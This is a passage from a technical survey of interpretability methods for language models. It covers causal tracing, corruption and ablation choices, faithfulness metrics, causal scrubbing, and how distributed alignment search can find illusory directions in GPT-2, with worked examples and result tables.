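| LLaMA2-7B, WikiBio | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 93.0% | 85.4% |

On CounterFact, even a perfect method for locating each fact could have improved the edits by little more than one point. This makes Hase and colleagues' result less surprising, because the best place to edit barely depends on the fact. On WikiBio, which uses longer biographical statements, the possible gain is six to eight points in GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B, but less than one in LLaMA2-7B. WikiBio would be a much better dataset for repeating their experiment on the first two models.

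For GPT-2 XL, the best single layers were 15 to 19, depending on the dataset, close to where the average tracing effect had peaked in 2022. Yet the layers that Datta and colleagues chose by tracing, though better than random ones, were usually worse than those chosen by a method based on gradients. On WikiBio, the layers chosen by tracing gave a rewrite accuracy of 68.9% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 82.6% for the best single layer.

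The choice of layer also made little difference to the success rate of edits in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which used a trained editing network on Gemma3. Edits to layers chosen by tracing succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for edits to the last three layers. Tracing had a clearer advantage on a stricter test of whether the edits generalised, where the rates were 75.0% and 70.9%.

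*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) concludes from Hase and colleagues' result that the tracing step is "hard to justify on its own terms", given how long it takes. Datta and colleagues' timings support this, because choosing a layer by tracing sometimes took about as long as trying an edit at every layer.

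## How the corrupted input, the replacement value and the measure change the result

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and found a clear peak in the middle MLP layers, but part of this pattern came from the noise they added to the subject. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda traced facts in the same model but, instead of adding noise, swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The peak almost disappeared.

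### Noise or a similar word

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts they had built. The two prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effect peaked around layer 16 with noise but hardly peaked with word replacement, whether they measured the probability of the right answer or the logit difference. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with word replacement.

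When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did, so noise does not always exaggerate effects. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. No simple correction would therefore convert one method's results into the other's.

They also tried both methods on the indirect object task, changing only the second "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For word replacement, they changed it to "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. The table shows how many heads of each type they detected.

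| | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate token heads (of 2) | S-inhibition heads (of 4) | Induction heads (of 2) | Negative name movers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement, probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement, logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

None of these combinations found more than one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names and left the second "John" unchanged, the logit difference picked out all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads. The first version of the experiment traces how the model works out which name to give, and the second traces where it handles the names themselves.

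The two kinds of corruption may give different results because noise produces inputs unlike anything in the model's training. The name movers usually put an average attention weight of about 0.6 on the right name. Word replacement kept this pattern but switched the two names, while noise split the heads' attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The split alone is weak evidence of a malfunction, because a working model could also divide its attention this way if it couldn't detect which name occurred twice. Stronger evidence comes from restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. This brought back the whole logit difference after word replacement but only 49% of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate token head that normally helps, look harmful.

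The results on a third task also favour word replacement. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With the logit difference as the measure, word replacement and noise each found five helpful heads, but only three were the same. Earlier and more careful studies had already identified four of the five that word replacement found. Noise also requires an arbitrary choice of strength. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used.

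### Restoring several layers at once

Meng and colleagues restored MLP layers in groups. To see how this affects the plots, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a whole group at once with the sum of the effects of restoring each of its layers alone. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum, respectively. The peak for single layers, at layer 15, was fairly weak.

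The layers in a group may compute something together that none can compute alone. Restoring them all also stops corrupted information from passing between them. In either case, the peak reflects the effect of restoring the whole group, but a plot that labels each group by its middle layer can lead readers to attribute the effect to that layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and restoring several only if the individual effects are small.

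### Probability or logit difference

These peaks also depend on the measure. If only two answers were possible, the probability p of the right one would follow from the logit difference (LD):

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−LD))

Suppose the logit difference in the corrupted run is −4, so p is 1.8%. Restoring a helpful component raises the logit difference to −2, and p rises to 11.9%, a gain of 10.1 percentage points. Restoring an equally harmful component lowers the logit difference to −6, and p falls to 0.2%, a loss of only 1.6 points, because p was already close to zero.

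Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, went undetected after word replacement because the model's probability for the original answer was already too low to fall much further. It averaged 0.03, so no head could score below −0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. With noise, the probability in the corrupted run was 0.13, which left enough room to detect the head. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and neither negative head was detectable by probability, although both were still detectable by logit difference.

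Probability can also rank helpful components differently from logit difference, because it depends on every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Mary" and "John" 10% each and all other words 80%. Head X adds 1.39 to the logits of both names. Head Y adds 0.69 to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts 0.69 from that of "John". Head X raises the probability of "Mary" to 25% and head Y raises it to only 19%, but only head Y increases the logit difference between the names.

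| | Probability of "Mary" | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 10% | – |
| Head X restored | 25% | 0 |
| Head Y restored | 19% | 1.39 |

Head X matters more when its effect is measured by probability, but has no effect when measured by logit difference. The logit difference result is the better one for studying how the model chooses between the two names. Head X is relevant to why the model says a name at all.

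Because probability is a curved function of the logit difference, two layers' joint effect on probability can exceed the sum of their separate effects even when their effects on the logit difference simply add up. For example, if the logit difference starts at −4 and two layers each add 1, each layer alone raises the probability by 2.9 points, but together they raise it by 10.1 points, 1.7 times the sum. This curvature cannot fully explain the inflated peaks, since Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% with the logit difference too.

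The choice of measure also affects the claim that the last subject token is special. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLP layers at that token and compared the total with that for the middle subject tokens. After word replacement, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference.

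### Scoring a whole circuit

The same choices affect faithfulness scores, such as the 87% of the full model's logit difference that Wang and colleagues' circuit kept when they ablated everything outside it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit with small changes to the method. They also compared the methods of seven well-known studies and found that no two were the same.

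The 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. When Miller and colleagues instead cut individual connections between heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. This result is awkward because it comes from the closest test of the claim by Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit in terms of connections and positions. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ignoring token positions also lowered the score. Averaging over a larger set of sentences raised it.

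The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged over prompts before or after the circuit's result is expressed as a percentage of the full model's. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a much higher score. The scores of individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look good even when the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many prompts.

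Even knowing how a model works may not settle which ablation method is right. Tracr compiles short programs into the weights of small transformers, so the workings of these models are known. One such model computes what share of the characters so far are x's. The only useful information that one of its attention heads receives from the input is the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves this information intact, and the connection from the input to the head looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the same connection look essential.

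Conmy and colleagues had graded three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation version of the circuit, although the searches used resample ablation or approximations to it, and none got a perfect score. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, graded all three against the resample version, and got perfect scores. They conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself define a correct circuit, because the ablation partly determines the circuit's task.

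### The replacement that does the least damage

Another of their tests shows that a replacement value can itself push accuracy below chance. Pythia-2.8B had to say which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the entire model gave an accuracy of about 33%, as expected from guessing. Replacing the activations with those from an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because the replacement supplied a wrong answer.

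Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of harm spoofing, as opposed to the deletion of information that ablation is supposed to measure. Their remedy is to replace a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a

Here the loss is the difference between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's. Gradient descent, starting from the component's average output, finds the constant a* that minimizes this loss. Because a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular one. Zero, mean and resample ablation also remove all such information, and none of them can cause less loss than a*. (The loss from a random replacement is the average of the losses from its possible values, so it can't be lower than the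 loss from the best constant.) Any extra loss from these methods must therefore come from the values they insert.

For the median attention head or MLP layer in the indirect object task, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. By these figures, most of the loss that the older methods measured for a typical component came from spoofing.

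Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit also compared much better with other circuits under optimal ablation. Automatic searches using the other methods found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, because researchers had built the circuit from a detailed understanding of the model.

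They then redid causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. The method itself partly produces the higher peak, because they chose each constant to maximise recovery from restoring that particular component. But that would not explain the lower values in the other layers, so the sharper contrast between layers is probably real.

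Optimal ablation measures only part of how much the model depends on a component, namely its dependence on the component's information about the particular input. If a head does the same thing on every prompt of a task, such as raising the logits of all names, a constant can replace its output and the head will look unimportant. Later components can also still compensate for the ablated one.

### Causal scrubbing

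Ordinary ablation tests whether a circuit includes the right parts. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make such tests stricter with *Causal Scrubbing*, which also tests whether those parts compute what they are supposed to.

The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about what information each part of the model carries. An algorithm then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, all in the same run. Suppose the input is a list of three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A encodes only whether the first number is greater than 3 and that component C is irrelevant. When the model processes (5, 6, 7), the algorithm may replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also greater than 3, and C's activation with the one from any input. If the model performs much worse after these replacements,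 the hypothesis has left something out.

Redwood Research scored hypotheses by how much of the model's performance was preserved, a test strict enough to show that plausible explanations were incomplete. A simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model recovered 35% of the performance, and several additions raised this to 86%. For a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, the score fell from 88% to 72% as the hypothesis became more specific.

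Causal scrubbing can accept wrong explanations. It cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. It may also give too high a score to a hypothesis that leaves out components that suppress the right answer, such as the negative name mover heads, because scrubbing disables the suppression.

Errors can also cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a model that is supposed to add up a list of numbers, but whose answer is always 2 too high. The last number on the list is either 1 or −1. Under a false hypothesis, the model ignores this number, so the algorithm replaces it at random. Half the time the value stays the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time the error falls to 0, and a quarter of the time it rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. Looking at the examples one by one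 would have shown that the hypothesis was false. The risk is greatest when the model performs poorly, because there is more room for improvements on some examples to offset the damage on others.

The authors also had trouble deciding what the scores meant. In a comment some months later, one of them wrote of results such as 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review, co-author Buck Shlegeris describes the work's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which helped persuade the team to leave the field. He adds that few others adopted the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad.

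### Why the distance between prompts matters

Noising and denoising can disagree because of AND and OR connections, as described earlier. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a more general account. For any component,

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

where the interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small is an extreme case. Restoring it in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Corrupting it in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which put it twelfth. The interaction was therefore −2.28.

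For a smooth score, they prove that

interaction = Δcᵀ H Δr

Here Δc is the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, Δr is the difference in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component, and H is the average curvature of the score as a function of the residual stream. If later layers respond linearly, H is zero and so is the interaction. Otherwise, the interaction can grow as the prompts become more different. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually shifted a head's activation from its clean to its corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the shift.

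They then ranked all the heads by noising and by denoising, and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

| Task | Model | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
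| Indirect object | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | A different year | 0.10 |

This seems to be an argument for keeping the prompts close together, but doing so can hide relevant heads. When the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, noising ranks induction head 5.5 second among all 144 heads. When it has the two names swapped, noising would leave that head and the other three induction heads out of the top 26, the size of Wang and colleagues' circuit. The induction heads help to detect that a name has occurred twice, and the swapped prompt still contains a repeated name. Close agreement between noising and denoising therefore does not show that either method has found every relevant component.

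Groups of heads interact too, which complicates faithfulness scores. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) proposed dealing with interactions by freezing some later heads at their original values, so that they cannot compensate. Freezing every later component would give the direct effect, and freezing none gives the total effect. The method averages over random choices in between. In the indirect object task, ordinary noising gave the backup name movers an effect of 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14. With this averaging, the backup name movers' effect fell to 0.60 and the main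 name movers' effect rose to 1.16.

They also score each circuit by how much removing it harms the task, minus the average harm to other tasks. This is useful because a circuit made of heads that matter for every task could pass the usual tests. Their search method outperformed the methods it was compared with on average across five tasks and three models, though partly on measures they designed themselves.

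### Unstable circuits

Two careful searches that use different methods may well return different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that the circuits automatic methods discover are highly unstable, and suggests estimating a distribution over possible circuits instead of looking for a single true one. Some of the instability may be noise from the gradient approximations these methods use, which better methods could reduce. The rest may arise because the model solves different prompts of the same task in different ways, in which case no search would find one circuit that fits them all.

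*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20% of the connections from two known circuits hardly changed how well they approximated the model. A circuit may therefore approximate a model well even if some of its connections are unnecessary.

### Which choice suits which question

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring what individual components do, and large ones for confirming that a circuit is complete. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the correct answer and its position in the first sentence. If the experimenter also swaps the first two names, the correct answer stays in second place, and patching traces only which name it is. If all three names are replaced with unrelated ones, patching traces everything relevant to the task.

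| Question | Suitable choice | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model handle one particular detail? | Replace one word with a similar one and patch single components | Anything the two prompts have in common |
| Which components can bring the answer back? | Denoising | Early steps that work only together with others |
| Which components does the answer depend on? | Noising, with clearly different prompts | Components with backups |
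| Which components lower the right answer? | Logit difference | Effects on words other than the two compared |
| Why does the model give this name and not the other? | Mean or resample ablation, with logit difference | Whatever makes it give a name at all |
| Why does it give a name at all? | Zero ablation, with a measure that covers other words | Damage may come from the unnatural zero value |
| How much does the model need a component's information about the input? | Optimal ablation | Work that is the same for every input |
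| Is a detailed explanation of the computation right? | Causal scrubbing, checked example by example | Features that always occur together |

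## A patch that works through a route the model does not use

Patching a whole component replaces all the information it carries. In the indirect object task, for example, the S-inhibition heads pass on both which name to avoid and whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. Patching one of these heads does not show which piece of information mattered. By 2023, several groups had therefore begun to patch only part of an activation.

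Researchers can patch one neuron at a time, but a neuron often helps to represent several features, and a feature is often spread across many neurons. Many researchers think models represent features as directions instead, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across all the entries of an activation, and the strength of that pattern gives the value of the feature. An MLP layer with 3,072 neurons has infinitely many directions, so nobody can test them all.

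### How distributed alignment search finds a direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed a way to search for them, distributed alignment search (DAS). They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that has to output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it computes

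h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

where a positive output means "true". The network is right on every input. One might guess that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. To test this, take h₁ from the run on (1, 1), where it is 0.60, and patch it into the run on (0, 1), where h₂ is 0.94. If the guess were right, the network would now behave as if both inputs were true. But the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

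The hidden layer keeps the two inputs apart, but not in separate units. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and rotating the hidden layer back gives two coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. If the experimenter swaps the first of these coordinates and then reapplies the 20-degree rotation, the output is 0.08, or "true".

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

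1. The researcher states a hypothesis about a feature. The hypothesis predicts what the network should output if that feature took its value from another input.
2. The network processes a base input and a source input, and DAS multiplies both activations by a rotation matrix.
3. DAS replaces a few coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its computation.
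4. It compares the output with the predicted one and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues scored the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts. In their method, the researcher has to choose how many coordinates to swap. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, learns that number too.

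DAS found structure that patching individual neurons had missed. One small network had to judge whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found directions for the two equality judgements with 100% accuracy, while groups of individual neurons reached at most 73%.

A perfect score did not establish what a set of directions represented. In a BERT language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found directions that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Geiger and colleagues then split those directions almost perfectly into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word. The model had stored the two words there, and the researchers had inferred the relation between them.

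They also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which were right half the time. DAS could not improve on chance when the hidden layer was small, but accuracy rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as a sign that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure. But the rise in accuracy also suggests that a search over enough dimensions can find something to exploit in a network that doesn't compute the feature.

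### The formula for patching a direction

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. For a single direction, one can write the patch without any rotation. Let v be a vector of length one, a the activation on the source prompt, and b the activation on the prompt that receives the patch. Then

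patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

The dot product v·a is the projection of a onto v, which measures how much of the pattern v the activation a contains. The patch replaces b's projection with a's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. To patch several perpendicular directions, the experimenter adds one such term for each.

A patch along v can change the output in the intended way only if two conditions hold. The projections on v must differ between the two prompts, because otherwise the bracket is zero, and moving the activation along v must be able to affect the output. Both conditions hold if v is the direction the model uses for the feature.

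Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that v can also meet both conditions by combining two directions that each meet only one. In an MLP layer, these are:

- a null direction n, which varies with the feature but which the down-projection matrix W₂ maps to zero, so it can't affect the output
- a dormant direction d, which would affect the output if it took an unusual value, but which has the same value on both prompts

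Suppose n and d are perpendicular and have length one, and let v = (n + d)/√2. Write δ for n·a − n·b, the difference between the two prompts along the null direction. Since d·a = d·b, the dormant direction drops out of the bracket:

v·a − v·b = δ/√2

patched activation = b + (δ/√2)(n + d)/√2 = b + (δ/2)n + (δ/2)d

The MLP layer then multiplies this by W₂. Since W₂n = 0,

MLP output = W₂b + (δ/2)W₂d

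The null direction n determines the size of the change, and the dormant direction d carries it to the output. Patching along n alone changes the activation, but W₂ removes the change. Because the two prompts' activations already match along d, patching along d alone changes nothing.

The effect is strongest when v mixes n and d equally. If v = n cos α + d sin α, the change along d is δ cos α sin α, which reaches its maximum of δ/2 at α = 45 degrees.

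### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes one number x, multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, and combines these with the weights (0, 2, 1):

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The network therefore returns its input, and only the third unit carries the signal. The first unit also equals x, but its output weight is zero, so it is a null direction. The second unit has an output weight of 2 but is always zero, so it is dormant.

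The network's hidden units are (1, 0, 1) on input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on input 5. Their projections onto the mixed direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Patching the value along v from the run on 5 into the run on 1 therefore adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), which changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

| Patched from the run on 5 into the run on 1 | Hidden units | Output |
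|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mixture of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixture does exactly as well as the third unit if we judge only by the output. But the patch leaves the third unit at 1, its value in the original run, and changes the output by setting the second unit to 2, a value that unit never has on any input.

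The table also shows that patching a whole group of units can have no effect even when patching a direction within the group has a large effect. Patching along the other mixture, (1, −1, 0)/√2, gives (3, −2, 1) and an output of −3. One mixture raises the output by 4 and the other lowers it by 4, so patching both units together changes nothing. One objection to calling the effect an illusion is therefore that the first two units could also be described as containing two real routes that always cancel.

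### The same effect in GPT-2 small

The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, send their position signal to the name movers in layers 9 and 10. The signal has two main values, first or second, so a single direction could plausibly carry it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this direction at the last token, both in the residual stream after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through, and in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP. That MLP lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

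The down-projection in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 outputs, so its null space has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the layer's total. Changing the activations along any direction in this space has no effect on the layer's output. DAS can use any of these directions along which the activations vary with the position of the names.

For the test, they patched between pairs of prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary" in both. If a patch transfers the position signal, the name movers avoid the wrong position, so the model should shift towards "John".

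They measured the shift by the fractional logit difference decrease:

decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before the patch)

If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls from 3.3, about the average in this dataset, to 1.65, the decrease is 50%. A decrease above 100% means that "John" now has the higher logit, and at 200% it leads by as much as "Mary" did before the patch. A negative value means that the patch increased the lead of the right answer, "Mary". The decrease is averaged over prompts.

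Their second measure, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model predicts "John". In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) define it slightly differently, as the share of prompts on which the patch reverses the model's preference between the two names. The figures are the same in both versions.

| Patch | Logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
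|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Null-space part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The ignored part alone | 13.9% | 0.4% |

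The MLP results closely match those from the toy network. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, while patching one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. The null-space part necessarily did nothing alone, but removing it cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Some effect remained, so the other part was not completely dormant.

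The learned direction was also close to the predicted equal mixture. Its null-space part had a length of about 0.65, and the rest had a length of about 0.75. If the decrease is proportional to the change in the layer's output, these lengths and the two decreases imply that about 84% of the difference between the two projections came from the null-space part, which the model can't use.

Makelov and colleagues also examined what the layer adds to the residual stream. Without a patch, its contribution to the direction that steers the name movers' attention differed only weakly between the two orders of names. With the patch, the difference was large and reversed. The patch had made the layer add a position signal that it barely adds on ordinary prompts.

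The patch could mislead a researcher even though its interchange accuracy was only 4.2% and the model still nearly always gave the right answer. Four heads write the position signal and three main heads read it, so one would not expect a single component to reverse the answer. A researcher who saw a 46.7% decrease from patching one direction at one token would reasonably count that direction as a major part of the circuit. Three components with the same effect would be enough to change the prediction.

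### Held-out prompts, more dimensions and random weights

DAS could have fit accidental features of its training prompts. Makelov and colleagues therefore trained it on two sentence templates and tested it on a third, with new names, objects and places. The figures in the table come from this test, so the learned direction had captured the order of the names beyond the training sentences.

DAS overfit when trained on only two names and one template, with clearly better results on the training prompts than on the full test set. Overfitting can make a direction look better than it is, but here directions in layers far from the position signal had only small effects, even on the training prompts. The 2024 version still warns that the illusion seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

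The MLP layer might still represent position, but in a form too complicated for one direction to capture. To test this, the researchers used DAS to learn 100 directions at once. In the MLP layer, patching these gave a decrease of 62% and an interchange accuracy of 13%, only somewhat more than the single direction. They then split each direction into its null-space part and the rest, and patched all 200 directions together. This is like patching the first two units of the toy network together, since variation in the null-space part can no longer change the dormant part. The decrease fell to 17% and the accuracy to 2%. The equivalent split in the residual stream made little difference, with a decrease of 190% before and 200% after.

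The last check used an MLP layer with random weights, scaled so that its output was typically the same size as the real layer's. Replacing the real layer might have made the model produce nonsense, so the researchers ran the random layer alongside it. They patched a learned direction in the random layer, calculated how much this changed that layer's output, and added only that change to the real layer's output. The effect was even larger than with the real layer's direction.

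A random layer has learned nothing about names, so this result is the strongest evidence that a successful patch need not reveal a learned computation. The real layer may still handle position, but DAS would have found an effective direction there even if it did not. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction depends more on where the layer is in the network than on what information the layer contains.

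The result also affects how to interpret the earlier test on random networks. Every weight in that test was random, and DAS could do little unless the network was very wide. In this case, the random layer received a position signal from trained heads and sent its output to other trained heads that respond to such a signal, so DAS only had to connect the two sets of heads.

### Why a search finds the mixture

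In the indirect object experiment, DAS searched for the direction with the largest effect on the logit difference. A mixture of a null and a dormant direction can have a larger effect than any direction the layer normally uses, so DAS can find such a mixture without searching for null or dormant directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, the two mixtures have effects of +4 and −4, which add up to the zero effect of patching both units.

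In their two-dimensional example, the input changes an activation by (1, 0), and the output's sensitivity to the two coordinates is (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction halfway between these two vectors has an effect of 1.207, the largest for any single direction. This exceeds 1 because it leaves out the perpendicular direction, which has an effect of −0.207. If the sensitivity is instead (0, 1), the input changes only the coordinate that does not affect the output. Patching the whole activation then has no effect, while patching the direction halfway between the two vectors has an effect of 0.5. Makelov's group described this second construction, which is an extreme case of one direction having a larger effect than the whole activation.

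A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will favour such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no learning and transfers only what the network computed there. In MLP layer 8, the gap between 46.7% for the learned direction and −8% for the whole activation is an obvious warning.

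Patching the residual stream direction also has a larger effect than its control, patching the whole residual stream, with a decrease of 140.7% compared with 123.6%. This doesn't make the direction illusory, because the illusion is defined by how the effect arises, not by its size. But part of the 140.7% may come from having searched for a direction with a large effect. Makelov and colleagues also calculated a direction from the attention of the name movers, without optimizing for an effect on the answer. Patching that direction gave a decrease of 111.5%, less than patching the whole residual stream.

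### Why the effect should occur in many MLP layers

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in only two settings, this one and factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where it is closely related to rank-one edits. But they expect it to be common. Their argument applies to any MLP layer between two components of a circuit when the first passes a feature to the second through the residual stream. Circuits often skip several layers in this way, so many MLP layers are in this position for at least one task.

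Such a layer almost always has a suitable dormant direction. In GPT-2 small, the down-projection matrices have full rank, so any given output, including the signal that the later component reads, has some pattern of neuron activity that can produce it. If the layer takes no part in the task, the pattern that produces this signal should hardly vary with the feature.

The null direction is less certain. The residual stream entering the layer contains the feature, and the first weight matrix preserves it, but the nonlinearity that follows could scramble it. The researchers tested this in GPT-2 small by adding or subtracting a small multiple of a random direction in the residual stream and training a classifier to tell which from the neuron activations. The classifier was right 69% of the time when the change was 0.01% of the length of the residual stream vector, and 99.6% when it was 10%. They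 also predicted the strength of random directions in the residual stream from the neuron activations, and explained 71% of the variance on average.

These two tests show that the neurons as a whole preserve the information, but the argument depends on the null space containing it. To check this, the researchers compared the arrangement of activations before the nonlinearity with the arrangement of their null-space part after it. The two matched fairly well in every layer except the first, with about 80% of the variance explained. The researchers also prove that if the match were exact, any two groups of inputs that a flat boundary could separate before the nonlinearity would remain separable in the null space.

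The argument is plausible but incomplete, since the match is approximate, the measurements come from one small model, and the size of the effect cannot be predicted from it. Still, it makes it hard to believe that every such direction is real. If DAS can find a position direction in almost any MLP layer between the two groups of heads, either all those layers help pass on the position signal or some of the directions are artefacts. Wang and colleagues' finding that few components matter for the task favours the second explanation.

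### What makes a direction credible

Makelov and colleagues still recommend using DAS at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and then checking how a direction produces its effect instead of relying on the change in the output. They applied these checks to the residual stream direction.

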